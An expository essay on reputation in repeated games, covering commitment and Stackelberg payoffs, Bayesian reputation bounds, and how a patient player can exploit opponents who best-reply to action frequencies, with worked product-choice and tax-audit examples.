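# Reputation and payoffs in repeated games against opponents who learn from action frequencies

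## Repeated games, commitment and learning from frequencies

In a repeated game, people play the same game over and over, choosing in each round with some knowledge of what happened before. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, calls repeated games economists' basic model of long-run relationships. They are used to study collusion between firms, the credibility of governments and trade on platforms like eBay. One branch of the theory studies reputation, or how a player's past actions shape what others expect of her, and therefore what they do and what she earns.

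In this branch, a patient player, such as a firm or a tax authority, stays for the whole game and weighs future payoffs heavily. Her opponent is usually a succession of customers or taxpayers who each play once and care only about that round. They look at her record before they choose, and the part they see or use is very often a frequency, such as 93 per cent of ratings being positive or four in five tax returns being audited. Her payoff is usually compared with what she would earn if she could publicly commit to one way of acting. Against some opponents, she can earn more than that.

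### The stage game

Each round is a stage game: a set of players, a set of actions for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time. Much of the theory concerns games with two actions a side, and the notation here follows Jehiel and Samuelson (2011), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*. The patient player chooses T or B (top or bottom row), the opponent chooses L or R (left or right column), and her payoffs are:

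| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | a | c |
| **B** | b | d |

Mailath (2007) introduces the subject in *Reputation Effects* with a standard example, the product choice game. A firm makes a low-quality (T) or high-quality (B) product. A customer buys a custom product (L) or a generic one (R). The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L (custom) | R (generic) |
|---|---|---|
| **T (low quality)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
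| **B (high quality)** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The customer's best reply is the custom product if quality is high and the generic one if quality is low. The firm's best reply is low quality whichever product the customer buys, since it saves the firm 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best replies to each other. This game has only one, TR, which gives each side a payoff of 1. Both would prefer BL, but if the customer chooses the custom product, the firm gains by switching to low quality. Players may also randomise, and a probability distribution over actions is called a mixed action, or mix.

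Her minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold her to when she foresees his choice and plays her best reply. If the customer buys generic, the firm still gets 1 by making low quality, so its minmax payoff is 1. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, point out that an opponent who plays only once will only choose an action that is a best reply to something she might do, so the minimum is taken only over such actions.

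### Payoffs over many rounds

To compare streams of payoffs, theorists use the average discounted payoff. If she earns u_t in round t, counting from zero, it is

(1 − δ) · Σ δ^t · u_t = (1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on the next round relative to this one. Jehiel and Samuelson interpret it as the probability that the game continues after each round. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by (1 − δ) puts it on the scale of a single round, so a steady payoff of 2 per round is worth exactly 2 for any δ.

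Patience means δ close to 1, and the limit payoff is the value that the average discounted payoff approaches as δ tends to 1. Arguments in this field often use two facts about this limit. First, an opening phase of fixed length does not affect the limit, however low its payoffs, because the first N rounds together have weight 1 − δ^N. For ten rounds, that weight is about 65 per cent when δ is 0.9, a little under 10 per cent when δ is 0.99, and 1 per cent when δ is 0.999. Second, the limit payoff from a repeating cycle is the simple average of the payoffs in the cycle. A firm that alternates between payoffs of 3 and 2, starting with the 3, gets (3 + 2δ)/(1 + δ), which is 2.53 at δ = 0.9 and tends to 2.5.

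### Why repetition alone settles little

Suppose the product choice game is repeated indefinitely and every customer sees the full history. Low quality and generic purchases (TR) in every round form an equilibrium, which pays the firm 1. In another equilibrium, the firm makes high quality and customers buy custom until the first lapse, after which everyone plays TR forever. A lapse gives the firm 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. This is no better than the steady 2 when δ is at least 1/2. Mailath reports that for such δ, the pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs fill the whole interval from 1 to 2. The general result behind this is the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, roughly any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minmax payoff arise in some equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with discounting, the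 theorem holds in every two-player game where both players are long-lived.

So the theory of plain repetition is compatible with both a firm that everybody trusts and one that nobody does. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, observe that the game remaining after any history is identical to the game at the start. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that a firm that has produced high quality for a hundred rounds is more likely to do so in the next round than a new firm.

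### The indifference frequency

What the opponent does depends on how likely he thinks T is. Write his payoffs as w at TL, y at TR, x at BL and z at BR. If one of his actions were always better he would simply play it, so assume that y > w and x > z: he prefers R against T, and L against B. (The opposite case is a matter of relabelling.) If he expects T with probability p,

- L gives him pw + (1 − p)x,
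- R gives him py + (1 − p)z.

L is at least as good when (1 − p)(x − z) ≥ p(y − w), that is, when p is no higher than

p* = (x − z) / (x − z + y − w).

This is the indifference frequency, p*, at which he is indifferent between L and R. He plays L below it and R above it. The formula depends only on his payoffs. In the product choice game, x − z = 3 − 2 = 1 and y − w = 1 − 0 = 1, which gives p* = 1/2, so the customer buys the custom product when high quality is more likely than low quality.

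Jehiel and Samuelson's second game, between a government and a taxpayer, works quite differently from the first. The government audits (T) or doesn't (B), and the taxpayer cheats (L) or is honest (R).

| | L (cheat) | R (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| **T (audit)** | 4, −2 | 3, −1 |
| **B (no audit)** | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

The tax at stake is 4. Without an audit, the government receives it if the taxpayer is honest, and the taxpayer keeps it if he cheats. Auditing an honest taxpayer costs each side 1. Auditing a cheat brings in the tax, recovers the cost of the audit and penalizes him. Here x − z = 4 and y − w = 1, so p* = 4/5, and keeping this taxpayer honest requires frequent audits. The stage game has no pure equilibrium. In its only mixed equilibrium, the chance of an audit is 4/5 and the chance of cheating is 1/5, which gives the government an average payoff of 3.2 whether it audits or not.

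### Commitment and the Stackelberg payoff

The patient player's commitment payoff is what she gets when she announces an action or a mix of actions, everyone believes her, and the opponent best-replies. Her Stackelberg payoff, named after the economist who first studied such leader-and-follower games, is the highest commitment payoff over all actions and mixes. Her pure Stackelberg payoff is the highest she can get if she may announce only a single action.

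In the product choice game a firm committed to low quality sells generic products and earns 1, and a firm committed to high quality sells custom ones and earns 2. The pure Stackelberg payoff is therefore 2. But full reliability is more than the customer requires. If the firm commits to low quality with some probability p below 1/2, he still buys custom, and the firm earns

3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

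If one product in three is bad, the firm's payoff is 2⅓, and if 49 in a hundred are bad, it is 2.49. If more than half are bad, the customer switches to the generic product and the firm's payoff drops to p, which is at most 1. At exactly half, the customer is indifferent, and Mailath and Samuelson count the reply that is worse for the firm, which here gives a payoff of 0.5. The firm can therefore get as close to 2.5 as it likes but never reach it, so its Stackelberg payoff of 2.5 is a supremum.

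In the audit game, a government that commits to audit with probability p below 4/5 faces a cheat and earns 4p, which is less than 3.2. With p above 4/5, it faces an honest taxpayer and earns 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p, again less than 3.2. At p = 4/5 both expressions equal 3.2, so the Stackelberg payoff is 3.2, and here a mix attains it. The pure Stackelberg payoff is 3, from always auditing. The government also earns 3.2 in the equilibrium of a single round, so commitment gains it nothing. It would earn 4 every round if it could audit only the cheats, but a fixed mix can't depend on what the taxpayer does in a given round.

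Repetition alone cannot bring the firm its 2.5, at any discount factor, when customers see the firm's actions but not the probabilities with which it chose them. The argument comes from Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin. Let v be the highest payoff that any equilibrium gives the firm. To earn more than 1 in the first round, the firm needs a customer who sometimes buys custom, and he will do so only if the probability of high quality is at least one half. The firm must then be willing to make high quality, which brings at most 2 today and at most v from tomorrow on. So v ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δv, which gives v ≤ 2. The firm will mix only if both actions are worth the same to it in the long run, so lower future payoffs must follow each profitable lapse into low quality and cancel the gain. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin's general formula for the upper bound gives 3.2 in the audit game, which is also the government's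 minmax payoff, so 3.2 is the government's only equilibrium payoff.

### Reputation and Bayes' rule

Theorists make past play affect opponents' expectations by adding uncertainty about the patient player's type. She is most likely an ordinary player who maximises her payoff, but with some small probability she is a commitment type, who plays the same action or the same mix of actions in every round. Her reputation is the probability that opponents assign to her being a commitment type. Even a very small initial probability can rule out the equilibria in which she earns little.

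Opponents revise this probability by Bayes' rule. They multiply the prior probability of each type by the chance that the type would do what they just saw, and rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose customers give a 10 per cent chance to a commitment type that makes a high-quality product nine times in ten, and a 90 per cent chance to an ordinary firm that they expect to do so four times in ten. After one high-quality product, the commitment type gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the ordinary firm 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the firm's reputation rises to 0.09/0.45, or 20 per cent. A low-quality product would have cut it to under 2 per cent.

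The customer bases his choice on the overall chance of low quality. Before the update this was 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.55, above p*, so he bought generic. Afterwards it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.5, exactly p*. A second good product raises the reputation to 36 per cent and lowers the chance of low quality to 0.42, so he buys custom.

An action changes beliefs about a player's type only if the types differ in how likely they are to take it. Mailath gives an example with one type that always makes high quality, one that always makes low quality, and an ordinary firm that in equilibrium also makes high quality. The first good product rules out the low-quality type and slightly raises the probabilities of the other two. Further good products never change the firm's reputation, because the two remaining types act alike.

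### Order and counts

In the worked example, the order of events does not affect the customers' beliefs. Two good products followed by a bad one lead to the same beliefs as a bad one followed by two good ones, because the customers multiply the same numbers in a different order. If they think that a type plays T with a fixed probability α in every round, the probability of any particular record with n_T plays of T and n_B plays of B is α^(n_T) · (1 − α)^(n_B), which depends only on the counts. Jehiel and Samuelson remark that opponents who reason like this lose no useful information if they see only the counts.

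The order of actions matters once the ordinary player's behaviour changes over time and opponents know it. Suppose a firm makes low quality in every fifth round and high quality otherwise. A customer who knows only the counts sees high quality at least 80 per cent of the time and always buys custom, so the firm's limit payoff is (4 × 2 + 3)/5 = 2.2. A customer who sees the sequence and understands the pattern buys generic in every fifth round, so the firm gets (4 × 2 + 1)/5 = 1.8, less than the 2 it would earn by always making high quality for customers who trust it.

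A player's opponents may rely on counts of her past actions because they have no other information. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) gives the example of eBay, which disclosed how many positive and negative ratings a seller had received in the last six months but not their timing. The Better Business Bureau, which ranks American firms, relies on summary statistics of the last 36 months. Opponents may also have the full sequence of actions but ignore the order, because they assume her behaviour is the same in every round. Her payoff can depend on which reason applies, since opponents who see only counts may still reason shrewdly about what produced them.

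*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a count-based learning rule as a function that takes the number of times a player has chosen each of her actions, over the whole game or the last m rounds, and returns the opponent's next action or mix of actions. The classic example is fictitious play, which best-responds to the frequencies so far. The paper compares what the player can gain against such a learner with her Stackelberg payoff, the most she can get by publicly committing to a fixed mix.

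A learner who counts actions over the whole game behaves the same way after TTB as after BTT. The player facing this learner can therefore reorder any stretch of her own play without changing anything that happens afterward, and can find the better order by comparing only the payoffs within that stretch. This step, called a history swap, makes it possible to work out her best play exactly in games where the number of possible histories would otherwise make this infeasible.

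## Opponents who see every past action and reason by Bayes' rule

The benchmark result in this field assumes that each opponent plays only once but sees every action the patient player has taken, in order. Each opponent also knows how every type of player would act after any history, and updates by Bayes' rule. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a small reputation is valuable even against these opponents. Suppose they give some positive probability, however small, to a type who always plays the action the patient player would most like to commit to. Then the patient player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that converges to her pure Stackelberg payoff as δ tends to 1.

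Reputation models date from 1982, when Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts studied a chain store that faces a fixed number of possible entrants, one after another. Fighting an entrant costs the store more than giving way. If everyone is sure of this, reasoning backwards from the last entrant implies that all of them enter and the store never fights. But if entrants think there is a small chance that the store always fights, they stay out until a final stretch, whose length doesn't depend on how many entrants there are. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9* that this prediction seems to depend on which commitment type the theorist adds. Fudenberg and Maskin showed in 1986 that a suitably tailored type can support a wide range of payoffs. Levine and Fudenberg got around this by looking for a payoff that the patient player can secure in every equilibrium, whatever other types her opponents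 consider possible, instead of solving for the equilibria.

### Counting the surprises

Suppose she plays the commitment action a* in every round. Let μ_t be her reputation at the start of round t, and let P_t be the probability that the opponent in that round gives to a*, averaging over all her possible types. The commitment type plays a* for certain, so after seeing a* Bayes' rule gives

μ_{t+1} = μ_t / P_t.

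P_t is at most 1, so her reputation never falls along this history. It jumps when the opponent thought a* unlikely. Now take a threshold q such that any opponent who expects a* with a probability above q best-replies to it. An opponent can fail to do so only if P_t ≤ q, and each time this happens her reputation grows by a factor of at least 1/q. After K such rounds it is at least μ₀/q^K, where μ₀ is the prior. A probability can't exceed 1, so

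K ≤ ln μ₀ / ln q.

In the product choice game, a customer buys the custom product if he expects high quality with a probability above 1/2, so q = 1/2. Suppose the prior is 0.01. Each time a customer buys generic and the firm makes high quality anyway, its reputation at least doubles, so after six such rounds it is at least 0.64. A seventh would take it to at least 1.28, which is impossible because reputation is a probability. There are therefore at most 6 bad rounds, which agrees with the formula's bound of 4.61/0.69 = 6.64.

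These rounds can fall anywhere in the game. Customers may also never come to believe that the firm is the commitment type. If they expect an ordinary firm to make high quality too, they buy the custom product every time, even though the firm's reputation stays at 1 per cent.

### From the count to a payoff

Let u* be her commitment payoff from a* and u_min the lowest payoff she can get in a round when she plays a*. Early rounds weigh the most, so the worst case is that all K bad rounds come at the start. Always playing a* therefore brings her at least

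(1 − δ^K) · u_min + δ^K · u*.

Her equilibrium strategy earns her at least as much as always playing a* would, so this bound holds even if she doesn't always play a*. K doesn't depend on δ, so the bound tends to u* as she becomes more patient.

For the firm, u* is 2. Its u_min is 0, the payoff from making high quality for a customer who buys generic. With a prior of 0.01, the bound is 2δ⁶, which is about 1.88 at δ = 0.99 and 1.06 at δ = 0.9. Other priors give the following bounds.

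| Prior | Bad rounds at most | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

The bound is useless when it is below the firm's minmax payoff of 1. With a prior of 0.01, it rises above 1 only once δ exceeds 0.89. Because the prior enters through its logarithm, a firm with a one-in-a-million reputation faces only 13 more bad rounds than a firm that starts at one in a hundred. For any fixed δ, the guarantee still disappears if the prior is small enough. Wolitzky notes that the shortfall is roughly proportional to (1 − δ)|ln μ₀|, so the prior can be much smaller than 1 − δ without lowering the bound much.

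A patient firm with a small reputation is therefore guaranteed a payoff of nearly 2, whereas repetition alone allowed any payoff from 1 to 2. In the audit game, a reputation doesn't raise the government's guaranteed payoff, because its Stackelberg and minmax payoffs are equal.

### Mixed commitment and noisy observation

The doubling argument works because the commitment type always takes the same action and the opponents see it. A firm imitating a type that makes high-quality products two times in three will sometimes damage its own reputation by making bad ones. Its reputation will also sometimes fall if customers see only reviews, which can be wrong. In 1992 Levine and Fudenberg extended their theorem to both cases by treating each observed action as a noisy signal of the mix behind it. If the long-run player keeps to the commitment type's mix, then with high probability the number of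 rounds in which opponents expect a signal distribution far from the true one stays below a bound that doesn't depend on δ. In all other rounds, opponents best-reply to a mix that would produce almost the same distribution of signals as the one she is playing.

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, derived explicit bounds using relative entropy, a measure of how badly someone predicts. If outcomes follow a distribution p and an observer predicts r, the relative entropy is

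d(p‖r) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/r(x)),

which is zero only if the prediction is right. Mailath and Samuelson go through the argument. The opponents' forecast of her whole record is an average over her types, in which the commitment type has weight μ₀. So they give any record at least μ₀ times the probability it would have if she were that type. It follows that if she acts like that type, their total prediction error, over however many rounds, is at most −ln μ₀. This total is also the sum of the expected errors in the separate rounds. A prior of 0.01 therefore gives an error budget of 4.61 for the entire game.

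A customer who buys generic from a firm that always makes high quality has given high quality a probability of at most 1/2, which is an error of at least ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing 4.61 by 0.69 gives 6.64 again. For the firm that makes high quality two times in three, the relevant error is the distance between a two-thirds mix and an even one, which is only 0.057, so the expected number of bad rounds can be as high as 81. Customers take much longer to be convinced of a mix that is close to their point of indifference.

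In exchange, the mix has a higher commitment payoff, 2⅓ rather than 2. To turn the error budget into a payoff bound, Gossner's method takes the lowest payoff she can get when opponents' errors are no larger than ε, and then the largest convex function of ε that lies below it. Evaluating this function at −(1 − δ) · ln μ₀ gives the bound. For the firm with a prior of 0.01, the relevant stretches are straight lines:

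- always high quality: 2 − 13.3 · (1 − δ),
- high quality two times in three: 2⅓ − 162.6 · (1 − δ).

At δ = 0.99 these lower bounds are 1.87 and 0.71, and the first is slightly weaker than the 1.88 from direct counting. At δ = 0.999 they are 1.99 and 2.17. The mix becomes the better type to imitate at a δ of about 0.998. The bound of 2.17 exceeds 2, the most the firm could earn in any equilibrium without commitment types. If customers give positive probability to a rich enough set of mixes, the lower bound approaches the Stackelberg payoff of 2.5 as δ approaches 1.

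Noise weakens the bound in a similar way. Suppose customers see only whether a review is good or bad, and a review is good with probability 2/3 after high quality and 1/3 after low quality. A firm that always makes high quality then gets good reviews two times in three, while an even mix of qualities would get them half the time. The critical error is again 0.057, and the number of bad rounds can again reach about 81. But Mailath and Samuelson point out that without a reputation, and with customers' purchases public, this noisy game has only one sequential equilibrium outcome, with low quality in every round and a payoff of 1. The gain over what the firm could get without a reputation is therefore larger, even though the bound is weaker.

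These results require that opponents see something that depends on her action, whatever they do themselves. Mailath and Samuelson describe a purchase game in which the customer first decides whether to buy, and the firm chooses its quality only if he does. If he doesn't buy, both get 0. If he buys, high quality gives each of them 1, while low quality gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. Customers who expect low quality don't buy, so the firm can't show them that it would choose high quality, and there is an equilibrium in which it earns 0 even though they give positive probability to the commitment type. Fudenberg and Levine noted in 1989 that their result needs modifying for games where the players don't move simultaneously. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, found that if opponents are also unsure how her actions affect the signals they see, there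 can be equilibria in which she gets much less than her commitment payoff.

### Opponents who are wrong about the ordinary player

The derivation hardly used the fact that play is in equilibrium. Watson (1993), in *A 'Reputation' Refinement without Equilibrium*, proved the result without requiring opponents' beliefs about the ordinary player to be correct. In Wolitzky's summary, it is enough that opponents best-reply to some strategy of the ordinary player, and that she best-replies to their resulting behaviour.

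The customers do need to share the same conjecture, because the count tracks a single reputation over time. Suppose each customer thinks an ordinary firm would make high-quality products until his turn and then make a low-quality one for the first time. He learns nothing from the earlier high-quality products, since he thinks both types would have made them. He still gives the firm the original 1 per cent chance of being the commitment type, so he expects low quality and buys generic. If every customer thinks this way, the firm can make high quality forever and never sell a custom product.

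Jehiel and Samuelson use Watson's result to show that the long-run player keeps at least the Levine–Fudenberg guarantee against opponents who reason from a simplified model and wrongly believe that the ordinary player's behaviour never changes.

### How often she takes the commitment action

A firm assured of nearly 2, the payoff from always making high quality, need not make high quality nearly all the time. Li and Pei (2021) show this in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* by studying the discounted frequency of the commitment action, which weights each round as the patient player's payoff does. For a broad class of games, they prove that this frequency can take any value from a minimum F* up to 1 as δ tends to 1. They assume that the commitment action isn't the patient player's best reply to the opponent's response, and that her commitment payoff is above her minmax payoff.

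F* is the lowest frequency of the commitment action that a mixture of situations can achieve under two constraints. The opponent must be best-replying in each situation, and the patient player's average payoff must be at least the pure Stackelberg payoff, since the patient player could get approximately that by imitation. In the product choice game, two situations are enough. In one, the firm makes high quality half the time and the customer, who is indifferent, buys custom, which gives the firm an average of 2.5. In the other, the firm makes low quality and the customer buys generic, which gives the firm 1. If the first has weight s, the firm's average is 2.5s + (1 − s), which reaches the pure Stackelberg payoff of 2 at s = 2/3. High quality then has a frequency of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

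Customers may get a good product only a third of the time from a patient firm that has a reputation to gain. In equilibria like this, the ordinary firm at some point reveals its type by making a bad product. It is willing to do so because its payoff from then on is about 2. At the other extreme, the firm always makes a good product, because one lapse would reveal its type and lead to a payoff of 1 from then on. The firm's overall payoff is about 2 in both cases, so the Levine–Fudenberg theorem can't be used to tell them apart, even though customers get good products much more often in the second.

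Li and Pei conclude that subsidising the low-end product can raise quality, because the subsidy makes customers more demanding about when they will buy the high-end one. In the game here, if buyers of the generic product receive a subsidy of 0.5, customers buy custom only if the chance of high quality is at least 3/4. The same calculation then gives a minimum frequency of 3/5 instead of 1/3.

### Reputations that wear out

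The bound applies to her expected payoff at the start of the game and doesn't cover what happens much later. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under noisy observation an ordinary player's reputation almost surely tends to zero. Their theorem requires that every signal can occur whatever she does, that enough signals would reveal her actions, and that the commitment action and the opponent's reply to it don't form an equilibrium of the stage game.

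The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ordinary player's reputation doesn't vanish. Opponents who have seen an unlimited number of signals and still can't tell the types apart must expect her to act like the commitment type. They will then keep best-replying to the commitment action for a long time, whatever the next few signals are. She can work this out, and since the commitment action isn't her best reply to theirs, she gains by departing from it. But then the types behave differently, and the opponents, who understand her incentives, will learn which one they are facing.

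In the game with reviews, both results hold at once. Mailath and Samuelson report that for any given prior, a sufficiently patient firm expects a payoff of at least 1¾ in every equilibrium. With a prior of 0.01, the entropy bound reaches this level at a δ of about 0.9985. But for high δ, there are equilibria with a payoff above 1¾ in which, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, the firm eventually makes low quality for generic buyers in every round. This is possible because the firm loses its reputation so late that the rounds afterward barely affect its payoff. Those rounds still matter to the customers who buy in them, and to anyone studying a firm whose history started long before the data.

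Customers can also learn the firm's type from sources other than its products. Mailath and Samuelson cover a case, due to Wiseman and Hu, in which everyone sees the firm's actions perfectly and also receives a signal in each round that points to its true type with a fixed probability. Customers eventually become almost certain that an ordinary firm is ordinary, but some of the guarantee remains because an unexpected good product still makes them revise that belief. If the signals are right 60 per cent of the time, the limit of the bound is 1.77. At 70 per cent it is 1.02, barely above what the firm can get by making low quality, and at 78 per cent the guarantee is gone.

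Reputations can last in some models. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson suppose that in each round there is a small chance ρ that a new player, with a newly drawn type, replaces the old one. Wolitzky reports that the current player's expected payoff after any history in equilibrium then satisfies roughly the same bound as if she were starting with a reputation of ρμ₀. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of this reputation, even rare replacements sustain reputation effects. Reputations can also last if opponents see only a short or unordered record, so that they no longer see old evidence.

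### Opponents who are patient themselves

If the opponent is also long-lived, he still comes to expect the commitment action a* when he keeps seeing it, but he may not best-reply to it because he has to consider how the other player will react. Wolitzky gives the example of an opponent who suspects that she will play a* only until he best-replies, and will then punish him as hard as she can. If he never best-replies, he can't find out whether this is true, however many rounds of a* he sees.

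The player who may be committed is worse off if her opponent is as patient as she is. *Lecture 5* (Pei 2023) gives an example by Cripps and Thomas in which the players' interests coincide, because both get 1 if she plays T and he plays L, and 0 otherwise. If the prior probability that she is committed to T is small and both are patient, there are equilibria in which both earn close to 0. In these equilibria, he plays R for a long opening phase because she might play B, and if he played L in the same round, both would get 0 from then on. She is indifferent between waiting and revealing that she is ordinary, which would bring a smaller reward sooner.

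The counting argument fails here because the threshold q now depends on δ. In Pei's construction, an opponent whose future is worth V if he plays R will play it as long as he expects T with a probability of at most V/(1 − δ + V), which is 0.98 when V = 0.5 and δ = 0.99. Each surprise then raises her reputation by as little as 2 per cent, so with a prior of 0.01 there can be 232 bad rounds instead of 6. As δ rises, the possible number of bad rounds grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), which cancels out the benefit of patience. Pei's inequalities imply that a prior of 0.01 allows equilibria in which each player gets only about 0.18, however patient they are. Chan showed in 2000 that, outside two special classes of games, almost any payoff above her minmax payoff is possible when the players are equally patient and the prior is small.

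She does better if she is much more patient than her opponent and he has little to fear from punishment. Schmidt proved in 1993 that she can secure her commitment payoff from an action that already holds him to his minmax payoff, since no punishment could leave him worse off. This is true of the chain store game, where an entrant who stays out gets exactly his minmax payoff, but not of the product choice game, where a customer who trusts a reliable firm has something to lose. Celentani, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that noise can also help her. If she observes her opponent's actions imperfectly, she will sometimes punish him by accident, and he learns what her punishments really are. Some results hold even with equal discount factors. In *Reputation with Long Run Players*, Atakan and Ekmekci study stage games in which the players move in turn and the advantage of moving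 first is as large as possible. In these games, if she may be a Stackelberg type, her payoff in every perfect equilibrium tends to the highest one that still gives her opponent at least his minmax payoff.

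## An opponent who best-replies to the running frequency

An opponent who uses fictitious play best-replies to the frequencies of the other player's past actions. Unlike a Bayesian opponent, he doesn't need a list of the types she might be or a theory of how each type behaves. Because the model has no commitment types, she has a record of past actions but no reputation in the technical sense.

Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, point out that theorists first proposed fictitious play as a way to compute Nash equilibria, not as a description of how people behave. In their version, the opponent starts with a weight for each of the other player's actions and adds 1 to the weight of whichever action he sees. He then treats each action's share of the total weight as its probability. A Bayesian would form the same beliefs if he were certain that she used the same unknown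 mix in every round and he had a Dirichlet prior over that mix. In machine learning, Ahmadi and colleagues call fictitious play empirical risk minimisation or follow-the-leader.

The opponent also considers only its payoff in the current round. Fudenberg and Kreps are uneasy about this assumption when the same two people play repeatedly, because each would have to believe that the other, unlike himself, never reacts to anything. The assumption is much easier to accept for a succession of customers or taxpayers who each play once.

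They also give an early example of how to exploit such an opponent. In the notation used here, her payoffs are a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 4, so B is better for her than T whatever he does. If she always plays B, he settles on L and she gets 2. If she always plays T, he settles on R and she gets 3, her pure Stackelberg payoff, but she can get more than that.

### A line through the origin

Plot her record as a point, with the number of times she has played T (n_T) on the horizontal axis and the number of times she has played B (n_B) on the vertical one. The opponent plays L if the frequency of T is below p*, which is the same as

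n_B > ((1 − p*)/p*) · n_T.

Jehiel and Samuelson describe the boundary as a ray through the origin. The opponent plays L above it and R below it. Its slope is 1 in the product choice game, where p* is 1/2, and 1/4 in the audit game, where p* is 4/5. Each T moves the record one step right, towards the R region, and each B moves it one step up, towards the L region. Starting weights like those of Fudenberg and Kreps shift the line without changing its slope, so they can matter only for an opening phase of limited length.

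She knows the rule and the record, so she can predict each of his replies, and she faces a planning problem rather than a strategic one in the usual sense. The problem is easy if her highest payoff is b or c. She plays B forever if it is b and T forever if it is c, and his best reply is the one she wants. The interesting games are those in which her highest payoff is a or d. Swapping the names of both players' actions turns d into a, so it is enough to study a. She then wants to play T against L, but each time she plays T she brings him closer to playing R.

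### The history swap

Jehiel and Samuelson use a zero-sum game to illustrate one ordering of the payoffs, a > d > b, c.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 7, −7 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 3, −3 | 5, −5 |

The opponent is indifferent between his columns when the frequency of T is 2/9. If she plays T with exactly this probability, she averages 35/9, or about 3.89, whichever column he chooses. This is both her Stackelberg payoff and the value of the game, the most that either side can guarantee against a capable opponent.

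Against fictitious play, her best plan is to play T whenever he is about to play L, and B whenever he is about to play R. By the one-shot deviation principle, we can prove this by showing that she can't gain by departing from the plan once and then returning to it. Suppose he is about to play L, and n plays of T will take the record across the line. She departs from the plan by playing B first.

| | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to n | Round n + 1 |
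|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | TL: a | TL: a | BR: d |
| **Departure** | BL: b | TL: a | TL: a |

He does keep playing L throughout the departure, because the extra B has moved the record further into the region where he plays L. Both rows contain n plays of T and one of B, so they end at the same counts and later play is unchanged. The rounds in the middle are also the same, which leaves only the first and the last to compare. The plan is better by

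(a − b) − δ^n · (a − d),

leaving out the common factor 1 − δ. Because d is greater than b, a − b is greater than a − d, and multiplying a − d by δ^n can only make it smaller. The difference is therefore positive at every discount factor. Jehiel and Samuelson make the same point in two steps. Starting from the plan, first lower the final payoff from d to b, which makes her worse off. Then move that b from the end to the beginning and push an a back to the end, which makes her worse off again because she gets the larger payoff later.

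The argument for the other side of the line is similar. Suppose he is about to play R, and n plays of B will bring him back to L. Under the plan she gets d for n rounds and then a. If she plays T first, she gets c and then d for n rounds, and again the counts agree at the end. The plan is better by

(d − c) + δ^n · (a − d),

which is positive too. In the zero-sum game the two differences are 4 − 2δ^n and 5 + 2δ^n.

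If the opponent plays L when he is indifferent, as he is at the start because the record is empty, the game goes as follows.

| Round | Record before (T, B) | Frequency of T | Play | Her payoff | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | none | TL | 7 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | BR | 5 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | BR | 5 | 5.67 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | 0.33 | BR | 5 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 1, 3 | 0.25 | BR | 5 | 5.40 |
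| 6 | 1, 4 | 0.20 | TL | 7 | 5.67 |
| 7 | 2, 4 | 0.33 | BR | 5 | 5.57 |
| 8 | 2, 5 | 0.29 | BR | 5 | 5.50 |
| 9 | 2, 6 | 0.25 | BR | 5 | 5.44 |
| 10 | 2, 7 | 0.22 | TL | 7 | 5.60 |

After nine rounds the frequency of T is exactly 2/9 and the cycle starts again. Each cycle has two payoffs of 7 and seven of 5, for an average of 49/9, or about 5.44. Her discounted payoff over the whole game is

5 + 2(1 − δ)(1 + δ⁵)/(1 − δ⁹),

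which is 5.52 at δ = 0.9 and 5.45 at δ = 0.99. It falls slightly as she becomes more patient, because the cycle opens with a 7.

T is her best reply to L and B is her best reply to R, so in this game she simply best-replies each round to an action she can predict. She never gives up a current payoff for a later one, and a player who cared only about the present would do the same. In the audit game, the same plan has the government audit exactly when the taxpayer is about to cheat, which yields a payoff of 4 in every round from the start, at any discount factor.

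### Playing B one round early

In the product choice game, by contrast, b is greater than d (2 versus 0). If the firm has to make some high-quality products to maintain its record, it would rather make them while customers still buy the custom product.

Suppose one more T would tip the opponent over to R. She can take the T now and repair the record afterwards, which gives TL and then BR, or she can play B first, which gives BL and then TL. Both leave the same counts. Playing B early is better by

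(b + δa) − (a + δd) = δ(a − d) − (a − b),

which is positive if δ exceeds (a − b)/(a − d). For the firm this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. The expression is the one from the first history swap, with n = 1 and the sign reversed. It could never be positive there, because d was greater than b.

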